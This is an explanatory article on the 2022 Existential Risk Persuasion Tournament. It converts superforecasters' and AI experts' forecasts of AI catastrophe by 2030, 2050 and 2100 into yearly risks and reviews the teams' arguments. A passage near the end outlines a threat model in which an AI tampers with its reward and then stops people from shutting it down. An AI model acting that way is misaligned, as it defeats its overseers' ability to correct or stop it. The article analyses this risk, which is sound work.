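# Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100: how superforecasters and AI experts spread the risk over time

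## The 2022 tournament: who forecast what, and by which dates

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by a given date. Until 2022 they came mostly from single authors and quick polls. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%. He defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith arrived at 5% by 2070. Each author chose his own event and end date, so the numbers were hard to compare. A forecast for one distant date also doesn't show when the danger would come.

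To collect comparable forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other sources, argued with one another and revised their estimates. For AI, FRI asked for estimates of the risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Both the superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts) and the AI experts placed almost all of the risk after 2030, but their estimates of the risk before then differed by a factor of 35. Neither group moved far towards the other, despite months of argument and prizes for persuasive reasoning.

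### Who took part

Eighty-nine participants were superforecasters and 80 were experts in various fields. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, swaps the two numbers, as does a companion forum post, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. That must be a mistake, because Hadshar's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI risk questions.

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others around government-funded forecasting tournaments. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at FRI who helped run the XPT, described superforecasters on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*) as people who, over a year or two, had given very accurate answers to questions such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether protests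 would break out in a certain country. Research supports the view that they stay accurate on such questions. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence either way for technical subjects such as AI, unprecedented events, or forecasts that reach decades ahead, and the XPT involved all three.

Karger personally invited many superforecasters and posted on the forum where they coordinate their work. Three told him they saw no real danger in these risks and did not want to spend time on them. The superforecasters who joined may therefore worry somewhat more about them than superforecasters in general.

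FRI looked for experts by writing to organisations working on existential risk, university departments, and research laboratories in universities and companies, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. The 80 people FRI chose were 32 AI experts, 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 specialists on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. Thirty of the AI experts answered the question on AI catastrophe, and 29 answered the one on AI extinction.

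Accounts differ on how expert the AI experts were. FRI says the sample included well-published AI researchers from leading industrial and academic groups. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and whose account Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so both accounts can be true.

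In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts (from all fields together) reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. These differences would tend to raise the experts' forecasts. Karger noted a possible bias in the other direction, since the most alarmed specialists may have declined to spend some 50 hours on a forecasting exercise when they could be working on the dangers themselves. FRI does not claim that its experts represent their fields, and the AI experts' forecasts are best read as the views of about thirty people, in a sample where many already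 worked on existential risk.

### Four stages of forecasting and argument

In the first stage, participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked them to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. Expert teams mixed fields, so an AI specialist might discuss AI with people who worked on climate or nuclear weapons. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts discussed the questions together, and participants updated again. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

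Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and their explanations came to more than five million words. Everything took place in writing on an online platform. FRI did not require video calls or steer pairs of opponents towards the point on which they disagreed.

FRI gave cash prizes for the most useful comments and explanations, which teammates chose by vote. Participants could also earn money by correctly forecasting nearer events, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. For dates after 2030, where the outcome will stay unknown for decades, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

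Every participant had to answer the core questions on existential risk. FRI also gave each one a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. McCluskey counted 59 questions in all and thought participants' efforts to persuade each other were spread too thinly over them. He would have preferred to argue about a few points central to the dispute, such as when a very capable AI would become dangerous.

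The two groups still disagreed after exchanging arguments. The AI experts lowered their forecast of AI extinction by 2100 from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, and the ratio between the forecasts fell from twelve to eight. The change is statistically significant by the usual test, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he puts little weight on that result, because the test treats the forecasts as independent and much else was happening at the time, including news that may have made the experts less worried. He called persuasion "largely a wash" overall.

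*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reaches the same conclusion about the four months of discussion. It suggests that participants behaved less like ideal reasoners weighing evidence than like people trying to confirm what they already believed, on questions so distant that nobody had to fear an embarrassing result. McCluskey's recollection partly fits this. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected the recent progress in AI was more hype, and that he found no way to make them look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

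Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later and GPT-4 the following March, so every XPT figure predates the period when most of the public first used a capable language model. In May 2023, FRI asked a few of the participants whether they wanted to change their answers. According to Astral Codex Ten, they mostly did not, though a few people's answers are weak evidence about all 169.

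### What counted as catastrophe and extinction

FRI asked about two outcomes. One was AI catastrophe, which the XPT defined as an event in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, or about 800 million people at the 2022 population. It is unclear whether any event in recorded history would meet this threshold. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but both lasted decades.

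For AI extinction, FRI asked how likely it was that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000", so an event that left a few thousand survivors would still count. Anything that kills nearly everyone this century would in practice also kill a tenth of humanity within some five-year span, so a consistent forecaster's figure for extinction cannot be higher than their figure for catastrophe by the same date.

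Earlier estimates had used definitions of AI catastrophe that ranged from people being annoyed about AI to AI wiping out humanity, and FRI spent about six months on its own wording. According to Karger, participants received about three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe. In their discussions, they interpreted "cause" broadly. The routes to disaster that Hadshar lists from the teams' write-ups include bioweapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and tiny self-made machines, so AI could cause deaths without a robot or program killing people directly. The XPT's categories can therefore overlap. For example, a pathogen that an AI system designed and released could belong to both AI risk and biological risk.

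The short forms of the questions give the dates only as "by 2030", "by 2050" and "by 2100", which most naturally mean the end of each year. A reader who queried some of FRI's statistics under the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* wrote of the risk "until the end of 2030", and the FRI analyst who replied did not object. On that reading, the three forecasts cover a little more than 8, 28 and 78 years from the close of the tournament. If FRI had meant the first day of 2030, the first period would be just over 7 years, and any yearly rate computed for it would be about a seventh higher. The choice hardly matters for the periods ending in 2050 and 2100.

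### Cumulative probabilities and medians

Each of these forecasts is the cumulative probability that the event happens by the given date. If a heating engineer gives an old boiler a 5% chance of breaking down by the end of this winter, 30% within five years and 80% within fifteen, the 80% includes the 30%, which includes the 5%. The chance that the first breakdown comes after this winter but within five years is therefore 30% minus 5%, or 25%. Someone who said 30% for five years and 20% for fifteen would have made a mistake, because a boiler that has broken down within five years has also broken down within fifteen.

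The superforecasters' 2.13% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 also includes their 0.01% chance by 2030. A low figure for 2030 and a higher one for 2100 reflect a view about when a catastrophe might happen as well as how likely it is. A forecaster could give such figures and still think AI very dangerous, as long as they expected the danger to come late.

For each group and date, FRI reports the median, the middle answer when all are ranked from lowest to highest. A single very high answer or a zero barely affects the median, and the superforecasters' answers on AI extinction by 2030 include both. Their median was 0.0001%, or one in a million, yet in the opening stage one of them answered 21.9%. Among some 88 people, that answer alone raises the ordinary average by about a quarter of a percentage point, roughly 2,500 times the median, so the average would mostly reflect one person's opinion.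 The geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root, is often used when numbers differ by factors of thousands. It fails here because at least one superforecaster's answer is recorded as exactly zero, perhaps through rounding, which makes the whole product zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's short-run questions against what had happened. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation in individual accuracy. Those questions covered events over only a few years, so they give no direct evidence about the accuracy of medians for 2100.

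A median doesn't show how far forecasters disagree, and the difference between two medians can be far from the median of the individual differences. For example, three forecasters might put the risk by 2050 at 1%, 2% and 6%, and the risk by 2100 at 2%, 9% and 7%, in the same order. The medians are 2% and 7%, so the group seems to place five percentage points of risk between the two dates. But the individual differences are 1, 7 and 1 points, with a median of 1. Subtracting one published median from another therefore gives only an estimate of the risk the group assigned to the years in between, and it may not match any forecaster's view.

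## The forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 as risk per year

The XPT's longest forecast period is almost ten times its shortest, so even if the danger from AI never changed, a forecast for 2100 would be much higher than one for 2030. Converting the forecasts to yearly risk, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not already happened, removes this effect. On this measure, both groups put the highest risk of AI catastrophe in the years 2031 to 2050. The superforecasters' yearly risk for that period is about thirty times their yearly risk before it. The conversion's one serious weakness is that it treats a group's medians as if they all came from one person.

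### The medians at each date

The table gives the medians Hadshar reports and the number of people who answered each question. The last two rows subtract the extinction forecasts from the catastrophe forecasts, so they cover events that kill more than a tenth of humanity but leave at least 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
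| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe short of extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0099% | 0.70% | 1.75% |
| Catastrophe short of extinction | AI experts | 0.33% | 3.9% | 9% |

Hadshar lists a forecast of 3.99% from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. This is nearly the same event that the two groups forecast, and the figure lies between theirs. She gives it for 2100 only, so it doesn't show how the risk is spread over time.

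Both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors, but they differed on how the share causing extinction would change over time. Extinction makes up about 4% of the catastrophe risk that the superforecasters added between 2030 and 2050, and 23% of the risk that the AI experts added. Between 2050 and 2100 the shares are 25% and 27%, so the two groups implicitly agreed that about one in four AI catastrophes in that period would cause extinction, although the AI experts thought a catastrophe far more likely.

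### From cumulative probability to yearly risk

The AI experts' forecasts of catastrophe for 2030 and 2050, 0.35% and 5%, can serve as a worked example.

Subtracting one from the other gives 4.65%. This is the chance, as seen from 2022, that the first AI catastrophe comes between 2031 and 2050. But a yearly risk for those years should apply to a world that has reached 2031 without a catastrophe, and the AI experts gave that a chance of 99.65%. Dividing 4.65% by 99.65% gives 4.67%. In general, if P1 is the cumulative probability at the start of a period and P2 the cumulative probability at its end, the chance of the event during the period, given that it has not happened before, is

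q = (P2 − P1) / (1 − P1).

The next step is to spread q over the years of the period. Suppose that the yearly risk, h, stays the same throughout. The chance of getting through n years without the event is then e^(−hn), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. This must equal 1 − q, and solving for h gives

h = −ln(1 − q) / n.

For the AI experts, −ln(1 − 0.0467) is 0.0478. Dividing by 20 years gives 0.00239, or 0.24% a year.

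Dividing 4.65% by 20 would have given 0.23% a year, so the logarithm makes little difference here. It matters more when the risk is larger. The AI experts' forecast rises by 7 percentage points between 2050 and 2100, which is 0.14% a year by plain division and 0.15% by the formula. The superforecasters' figures are so small that both methods give almost the same answer.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, made a similar conversion of the XPT's pandemic forecasts to weigh the benefits of faster science against the danger that it will help people build new pathogens. He used yearly steps instead of a continuous rate. If the chance of an event is r in every year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − r)^n, so r = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n). For the AI experts between 2031 and 2050, his formula gives 0.2387% per year and the continuous formula above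 gives 0.2389%.

The choice of start and end dates matters more. Clancy counted seven years from 2023 to 2030, but the XPT questions about pathogens, which he quotes in full, cover events "by the end of 2030", which is eight years from the start of 2023. His yearly risks for the years before 2031 are therefore about a seventh too high. The wording also supports reading the AI questions the same way, so the figures below use a first period of 8 years and 2 months, counted from the close of the tournament.

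### When the yearly risk is highest

| Yearly risk | To end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

The superforecasters' yearly risk of AI catastrophe is about one in 80,000 up to the end of 2030. It rises to one in 2,800 between 2031 and 2050, then falls by about a fifth after 2050. The AI experts' yearly risk starts at one in 2,300, rises to one in 420 and then falls by more than a third over the same periods. Both groups put the highest yearly risk between 2031 and 2050, but the superforecasters' risk rises more sharply, by a factor of thirty compared with between five and six for the AI experts.

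The yearly risk of extinction in the AI experts' forecasts again peaks between 2031 and 2050, but in the superforecasters' forecasts it keeps rising and is almost five times higher after 2050 than in the two decades before. Taken at face value, the superforecasters' numbers imply that AI catastrophes become somewhat rarer in the second half of the century but much more likely to cause human extinction.

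About 0.5% of the superforecasters' total risk of AI catastrophe through 2100 falls before the end of 2030, and about 34% before the end of 2050. For the AI experts, the shares are about 3% and 42%. If the yearly risk were constant, the shares would be 10 or 11% by the end of 2030 and 36 to 38% by the end of 2050. Both groups therefore put far less risk in the 2020s than a constant yearly risk would imply. By 2050, the superforecasters' share is close to the constant-risk figure and the AI experts' is above it.

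More than half of each group's risk falls after 2050, even though the yearly risk is lower then, because the last period contains 50 years and the one before it only 20. The yearly figures for catastrophe imply that neither group thought the late century the most dangerous time, though a reader who looks only at the cumulative figures could easily conclude that both did.

### Where the two groups disagree most

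| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts' forecast as a multiple of the superforecasters' | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |

It is tempting to say that the two groups disagreed more about the far future than about the near future. That is true of the gap in percentage points, which grows from a third of a point to almost ten, and false of the ratio, which shrinks from 35 to less than 6. Extinction shows the same pattern more strongly. The AI experts' forecast is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100, while the gap grows from 0.02 to 2.62 points. (Hadshar's text describes the AI experts' forecasts for 2100 as around four times as high for catastrophe and around ten times as high for extinction, but the medians in her table give 5.6 and 7.9.)

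The gap between superforecasters and AI experts grows partly because cumulative probabilities never fall. If one group sees more risk than the other in every period, the gap will generally widen with each later date. The gap in yearly risk can also narrow. It is 0.04 percentage points a year up to 2030, 0.20 between 2031 and 2050, and 0.12 after that. By this measure, the groups disagreed most about the 2030s and 2040s.

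The ratio of 35 is the product of two smaller ratios. The AI experts' forecast for the whole century is 5.6 times the superforecasters', and they put about 6.2 times as large a share of their total before the end of 2030. Counted in multiples, roughly half of the disagreement about 2030 is therefore about the risk over the whole century, and the other half is about how soon the danger could begin. By 2050, the ratio due to timing falls to 1.2.

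If the superforecasters' risk for 2031 to 2050 is spread evenly over those years, their cumulative forecast reaches 0.35%, the AI experts' figure for 2030, in about 2040. In 2100 it is still below the AI experts' figure for 2050.

Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs the difference between the forecasts, because expected harm depends on the probability. A 35-fold disagreement may involve little expected harm if both probabilities are tiny. The ratio is better for seeing how much two groups' views of the world differ.

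Neither measure will let observers settle the dispute soon. The superforecasters put the chance of no AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 99.99%, and the AI experts put it at 99.65%. That outcome is only 1.003 times as likely on the superforecasters' view, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion about which group was right. Even if the whole century passes without a catastrophe, the factor is only 1.11.

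Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not particularly extreme short-range ones. They also found that these participants overestimated how much long-range risk from AI other people would forecast. These participants were identified by their level of worry and may not be the same people as the thirty AI experts, and the short-range forecasts in the XPT were mostly about things other than catastrophe, such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The finding about short-range forecasts is consistent with a 35-fold difference over catastrophe by 2030, because that difference is only a third of a percentage point and would look small on most scales.

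### Nuclear war and other risks

The superforecasters answered the same questions about other dangers, so their forecasts for AI can be compared with those for dangers with a different history. The table shows their median forecasts for catastrophe from each cause, using the same threshold as for AI, and the yearly risks calculated as above.

| Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly to 2030 | Yearly 2031–2050 | Yearly 2051–2100 |
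|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Natural hazards other than disease | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0003% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| All causes | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.11% |

The yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe is nearly flat. It rises by about a tenth after 2030 and falls by a third after 2050, whereas the yearly risk from AI rises thirtyfold. This pattern would make sense if the superforecasters saw nuclear war as a present danger and thought an AI catastrophe would need technology not yet built. They consider a nuclear catastrophe 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but only about twice as likely by 2100. Between 2031 and 2050, the yearly risk from nuclear weapons is less than double the risk from AI.

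AI accounts for about 1% of the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe from all causes by 2030, 19% by 2050 and 24% by 2100. These shares are rough because FRI asked about all causes in a separate question, the categories can overlap, and medians for different causes don't have to add up to the median for the total.

The superforecasters' forecasts imply a roughly flat yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe, but a yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war that rises about tenfold over the century. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100. Nuclear weapons are not a new technology, and it isn't obvious why they should become ten times as likely to cause human extinction while remaining about as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters may have expected larger arsenals. But people choosing between extremely small numbers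 may pick ones that rise steeply with the date, whatever the danger. This may also explain some of the rise in their forecasts of AI extinction.

The superforecasters' medians imply that the yearly risk from natural hazards such as asteroid impacts doubles after 2030, although there is no reason for these hazards to become more frequent. A doubling can therefore appear where the real danger is constant, either because people round their answers or because medians for different dates are inconsistent. These effects are far too small to explain the thirtyfold rise in the yearly risk of AI catastrophe, but they could explain its fall by a fifth after 2050.

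The superforecasters still treated AI as important despite their low early figures. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, assign 100 new researchers, and spend $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on such risks. According to Hadshar, both groups gave AI the largest share in every case, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. She suggests that they considered nuclear weapons more dangerous overall but thought AI was underfunded relative to its danger.

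### The limits of subtracting medians

Every yearly risk above depends on subtracting one median from another, and the difference may not match any forecaster's view. The subtraction can even create a pattern over time that no one in the group believes in, and the peak between 2031 and 2050 may be such a pattern.

Suppose three people forecast AI catastrophe. Anna thinks the danger will grow for as long as AI improves. Ben thinks AI carries a tiny risk that never changes. Carla thinks the next few years are the most dangerous, because people will be using a technology they have not yet learned to control. Their forecasts are below, with the earliest period taken as eight years.

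| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly to 2030 | Yearly 2031–2050 | Yearly 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1% | 4% | 20% | 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.36% |
| Ben | 0.08% | 0.28% | 0.78% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Carla | 3% | 5% | 6% | 0.38% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Median forecast | 0.1% | 4% | 6% | 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.04% |

Anna's yearly risk rises throughout, Ben's is flat and Carla's falls throughout. The median forecast is Anna's for 2030 and 2050 and Carla's for 2100. Converted to risk per year, these medians rise about sixteenfold after 2030, from 0.0125% to 0.199%, and then drop by four-fifths after 2050. None of the three forecasts a rise followed by a fall. Converting each person's forecasts first and then taking the median yearly risk for each period gives 0.01%, 0.10% and 0.02%, which still peaks in the middle period. The only reliable method is to convert each person's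 forecasts separately and count how many people have their highest yearly risk in each period. This can be done for the XPT because FRI has made the individual answers available.

Clancy ran into something similar with pandemics. To see what the most pessimistic specialists on biological risk believed, he read values near the ninetieth percentile off the charts for each date and arrived at a 5% chance of a major engineered pandemic by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. After an adjustment described below, these imply a yearly risk of about 0.75% up to 2030, 0.34% up to 2050 and 0.64% after that. There is no obvious reason for the danger to halve and then almost double. More likely, the pattern arose because different specialists were near the ninetieth percentile at each date, or because round numbers chosen by eye don't form a smooth curve.

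The peak in the AI forecasts also depends on small differences between medians. If the superforecasters' median for 2050 had been 0.6% instead of 0.73%, the peak would have disappeared, because their yearly risk would have been slightly higher after 2050 than before it. If the AI experts' median for 2050 had been 4% instead of 5%, their yearly risk would have been almost the same before and after 2050, at 0.19% and 0.17%. Changes of this size are within the uncertainty of the medians. For catastrophe from all causes by 2100, the superforecasters' median is 9.04%, and FRI's 95% confidence interval, which Clancy reproduces, runs from 6.13% to 10.25%. Clancy's own results on pandemics also tend to peak between 2030 and 2050, but he warns that most changes from one period to the next are much smaller than the spread of opinion and are only weak evidence. The rise in AI risk after 2030 is much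 less sensitive to such differences. Even if the superforecasters' median for 2030 had been ten times as high, their yearly risk would still have roughly tripled after that year.

Even where the fall in yearly risk after 2050 is real, forecasters may not have expected AI to become steadily safer. The formula accounts for the chance that an AI catastrophe has already happened, but not for other ways the question might be settled by then. For instance, a forecaster might believe that by 2050 humanity will either have suffered a catastrophe or have AI permanently under control. That person would give a low yearly risk after 2050, even if they thought the danger would be as great as ever in any world where AI was not yet under control.

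Clancy tried to correct for this in the pandemic forecasts by estimating the risk in a world broadly like today's. He assumed that engineered pandemics would stop being possible if humanity died out from another cause or if AI transformed the economy. From the XPT's other questions, he estimated the chance of either happening by 2100 at 3.65% for the superforecasters and 30.1% for the specialists. Most of the specialists' figure came from the AI experts' 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year. The correction raised the biological specialists' forecast of a major engineered pandemic by 2100 from 10.25% to 14.62%, and their yearly risk after 2050 from 0.05% to 0.13%. The peak remained but became much less pronounced. The correction requires strong assumptions, above all that a world transformed by AI has no engineered pandemics, and it doesn't directly apply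 to catastrophes that AI itself causes. But it does show how much of a late fall in yearly risk can come from the chance that the world will have changed radically.

Each yearly risk is an average over its period, so the risk may change suddenly within that period. For the pandemic forecasts, Clancy assumed that new biological capabilities would raise the danger at a single point, and asked how high the risk would then have to be to match the medians. If the change comes in 2038, the superforecasters' yearly risk from engineered pandemics rises to 0.08%, compared with an average of 0.06% for 2030 to 2050. The effect can be larger for AI because the superforecasters' early risk is so small. If their yearly risk of AI catastrophe stayed at 0.0012% until the end of 2040, it would have to rise to 0.07% in the 2040s, twice the average for 2030 to 2050, to match their 2050 forecast. The XPT collected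 no forecasts for dates between 2030 and 2050, so its medians are equally consistent with a rise in risk in 2031 and one ten years later.

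## Why forecasters put early risk low or high

XPT participants placed most of the danger from AI after 2030, but many of the reasons they gave would lower the risk in every decade. For example, killing 800 million people would be as hard in the 2060s as in the 2020s unless something else changed. The main reason for low risk before 2030 in particular was that a catastrophe would require AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI able to replace human labour across the board), which was still some breakthroughs away. The best reason for a higher early figure is that AI could help start a nuclear war or a pandemic before anyone builds AGI.

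If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.2% by 2030 and 4% by 2100, then comes to believe that defenders would stop half of all AI attacks, her figures fall to 0.1% and 2%. The later figure is still twenty times the earlier one. If she instead comes to believe that dangerous AI will arrive ten years later than she thought, her 2030 figure may drop almost to zero while her 2100 figure hardly changes. The superforecasters' forecast for 2100 is 213 times their forecast for 2030, but a constant yearly risk would make it only about ten times as high. Explaining the difference requires a factor that changes over time.

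### How the teams recorded their arguments

Each team summarized the main arguments its members had made, and Hadshar quotes from the summaries of nine teams. The teams included both superforecasters and experts. The summary writers usually referred to "optimists" and "pessimists", or to members with lower and higher forecasts, so readers can seldom tell whether an argument came from a superforecaster or an expert.

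The summaries also don't show how many people accepted an argument or how much it changed their forecasts. Two of the nine teams supply most of the quotations on the catastrophe question, so an argument may appear often because one team wrote at length. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that research assistants and analysts had condensed about a million words on AI risk, and that readers see the debate filtered through the summarizers' understanding of it.

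### Whether a catastrophe has to wait for AGI

One team argued against both catastrophe and extinction on the grounds that many specialists doubted the methods of 2022, mainly training bigger neural networks on more data, would ever lead to AGI. It added that extinction would probably require AGI rather than existing AI. Another team described the research of the time as a dead end for AGI in its summary. Some participants thought progress would depend on a better understanding of the human mind.

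The opposing view was the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs, only more computing power and data. Hadshar's companion post on AI timelines quotes a team that thought the hypothesis had made early dates more credible. The team also objected that earlier approaches to AI had improved very quickly and then reached their limits. Such growth follows an S-shaped curve, and during the steep part nobody can tell from the curve alone when it will level off.

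The need for a breakthrough is the clearest argument for a low risk figure for 2030 in particular, because an unknown discovery has much less time to happen in eight years than in 78. But the argument doesn't justify great confidence. One team that expected at least one paradigm shift, and probably a few, added that it is extremely difficult to predict when a scientific breakthrough will come. The need for a breakthrough is therefore a reason to be unsure about 2030 as well as to expect delay.

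Participants who doubted that AGI would come soon also pointed to a long record of overoptimistic predictions. Several mentioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil, many of whose predictions for 2019 had failed. According to one team, members who expected advanced AI within a decade were extrapolating from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who expected it later gave more weight to some 75 years of research and its many missed predictions.

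Others replied that AI had recently been advancing faster than predicted. One participant listed PaLM, Minerva, AlphaCode and Imagen, four Google and DeepMind systems that write text, solve mathematical problems, write programs and make pictures. The participant thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of them very unlikely by 2022. Another team noted that the Metaculus forecast date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer within a year.

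Both records can be accurate. People had predicted general AI too early and progress on particular tasks too late, and one team remarked that AI for particular tasks is not AGI. McCluskey, the superforecaster who thought his colleagues had mistaken real progress for hype, conceded that an industry rarely switches quickly from decades of overstating its progress to understating it, but he believed that this had happened. The missed dates are a fair reason to expect AGI later than its enthusiasts do, which lowers estimates of early risk more than estimates of late risk. They are weaker evidence that early risk is extremely low, because those predictions would have failed whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2098.

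It is also doubtful how much this dispute had to do with people's views of the danger. FRI compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and Karger said that their median forecasts on short-run questions differed little. People who expected very different amounts of harm by 2100 expected much the same progress over the next few years. Karger thought this might be because a flat line and the beginning of an exponential curve look alike. (By 2024 he expected that both the superforecasters and the AI experts would turn out to have underestimated the cost of the largest AI training run, the superforecasters by more.)

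One team expected governments, protesters and criminals to delay AGI by attacking AI systems, for instance by corrupting training data or sabotaging data centers. It thought these attacks might sometimes even reverse progress. Another team could not decide whether war would slow AI progress by interrupting research or speed it up by starting an arms race. Either way, attacks and wars would shift the danger by some years and make little difference to a forecast for 2100.

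### The difficulty of killing a tenth of humanity

Some participants reasoned from the base rate, which is how often such events have happened before. Almost nothing in recorded history has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, and one team thought the logistics would make such an event very unlikely. This argument supports a low figure at every date, so it gives no reason to think the 2020s are safer than the 2060s. It also becomes less informative as technology moves further from historical precedent.

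Teams developed the argument about logistics much further for extinction, which would leave no more than 5,000 survivors. One participant pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to tribes with no contact with the outside world. Another team argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down such people than to exterminate every raccoon, because neither could threaten it.

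The difficulty of reaching remote populations doesn't make catastrophe less likely, because an attack on large cities alone could kill a tenth of humanity. One team that stressed how hard it would be to find isolated groups accepted that nuclear weapons or pathogens could kill most of the world's population. The argument about remote populations helps to explain why the superforecasters' forecast of extinction by 2030 is only a hundredth of their forecast of catastrophe. But if it were the whole explanation, that fraction should stay about the same over time, and it rises to 18% by 2100. The best reply to this argument in the summaries is that AGI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of. If so, remote populations would become easier to reach as AI improved.

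An argument about logistics does support a low early figure for catastrophe. One team pointed out that making a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work and knowledge that intelligence alone doesn't supply, and might require help from the people it was meant to kill. The team had similar doubts about tiny machines and specially designed proteins, which someone would have to manufacture and spread in enormous quantities. An AI system in the 2020s would have to rely on laboratories and factories run by people, but later systems might not if people automate more of the work.

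On extinction, another team argued that people would fight back while an AI was still trying to gain control of mines, chip factories and robot production. It named the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. On catastrophe, a team answered the general point about logistics by citing COVID-19, which had shown how much damage disrupted supply chains can do. An AI that controlled those chains might cause great harm without building anything, but gaining that control would probably be harder before 2030 than after.

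AI could also strengthen defences. One team wrote that AI might make a nuclear first strike less tempting as well as more, that small armed drones might be vulnerable to weapons designed to shoot them down, and that AI might help to produce vaccines as well as pathogens. It added that defences against drones lag several years behind the drones, and that producing antidotes or vaccines on a large scale takes time. Stronger defences are a reason to expect less risk in the long run, but they give little support to a low forecast for the early years, because the lag would leave people most exposed just after a new weapon appeared.

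### Motives, weapons and regulation

Some participants saw no reason why AI would want to harm people. One suggested that a vastly superior AI might see humans as ants, a nuisance but easy to deal with. The same participant thought that if such an AI took an interest in human affairs, it would rather control people than destroy them.

The team attributes part of the most detailed reply to its AI expert, and few other arguments in the summaries can be tied to a type of participant. A system trained to maximise a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to change the system or shut it down. The system could foresee this and would then have a reason to stop them. The AI expert thought the result would probably be disastrous for humanity. The argument requires a system able to defeat human attempts to switch it off, though not one that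 hates people, so it places most of the danger after the arrival of very advanced AI. A forecaster who accepts it should raise the later figures more than the one for 2030, unless they expect such systems within a few years.

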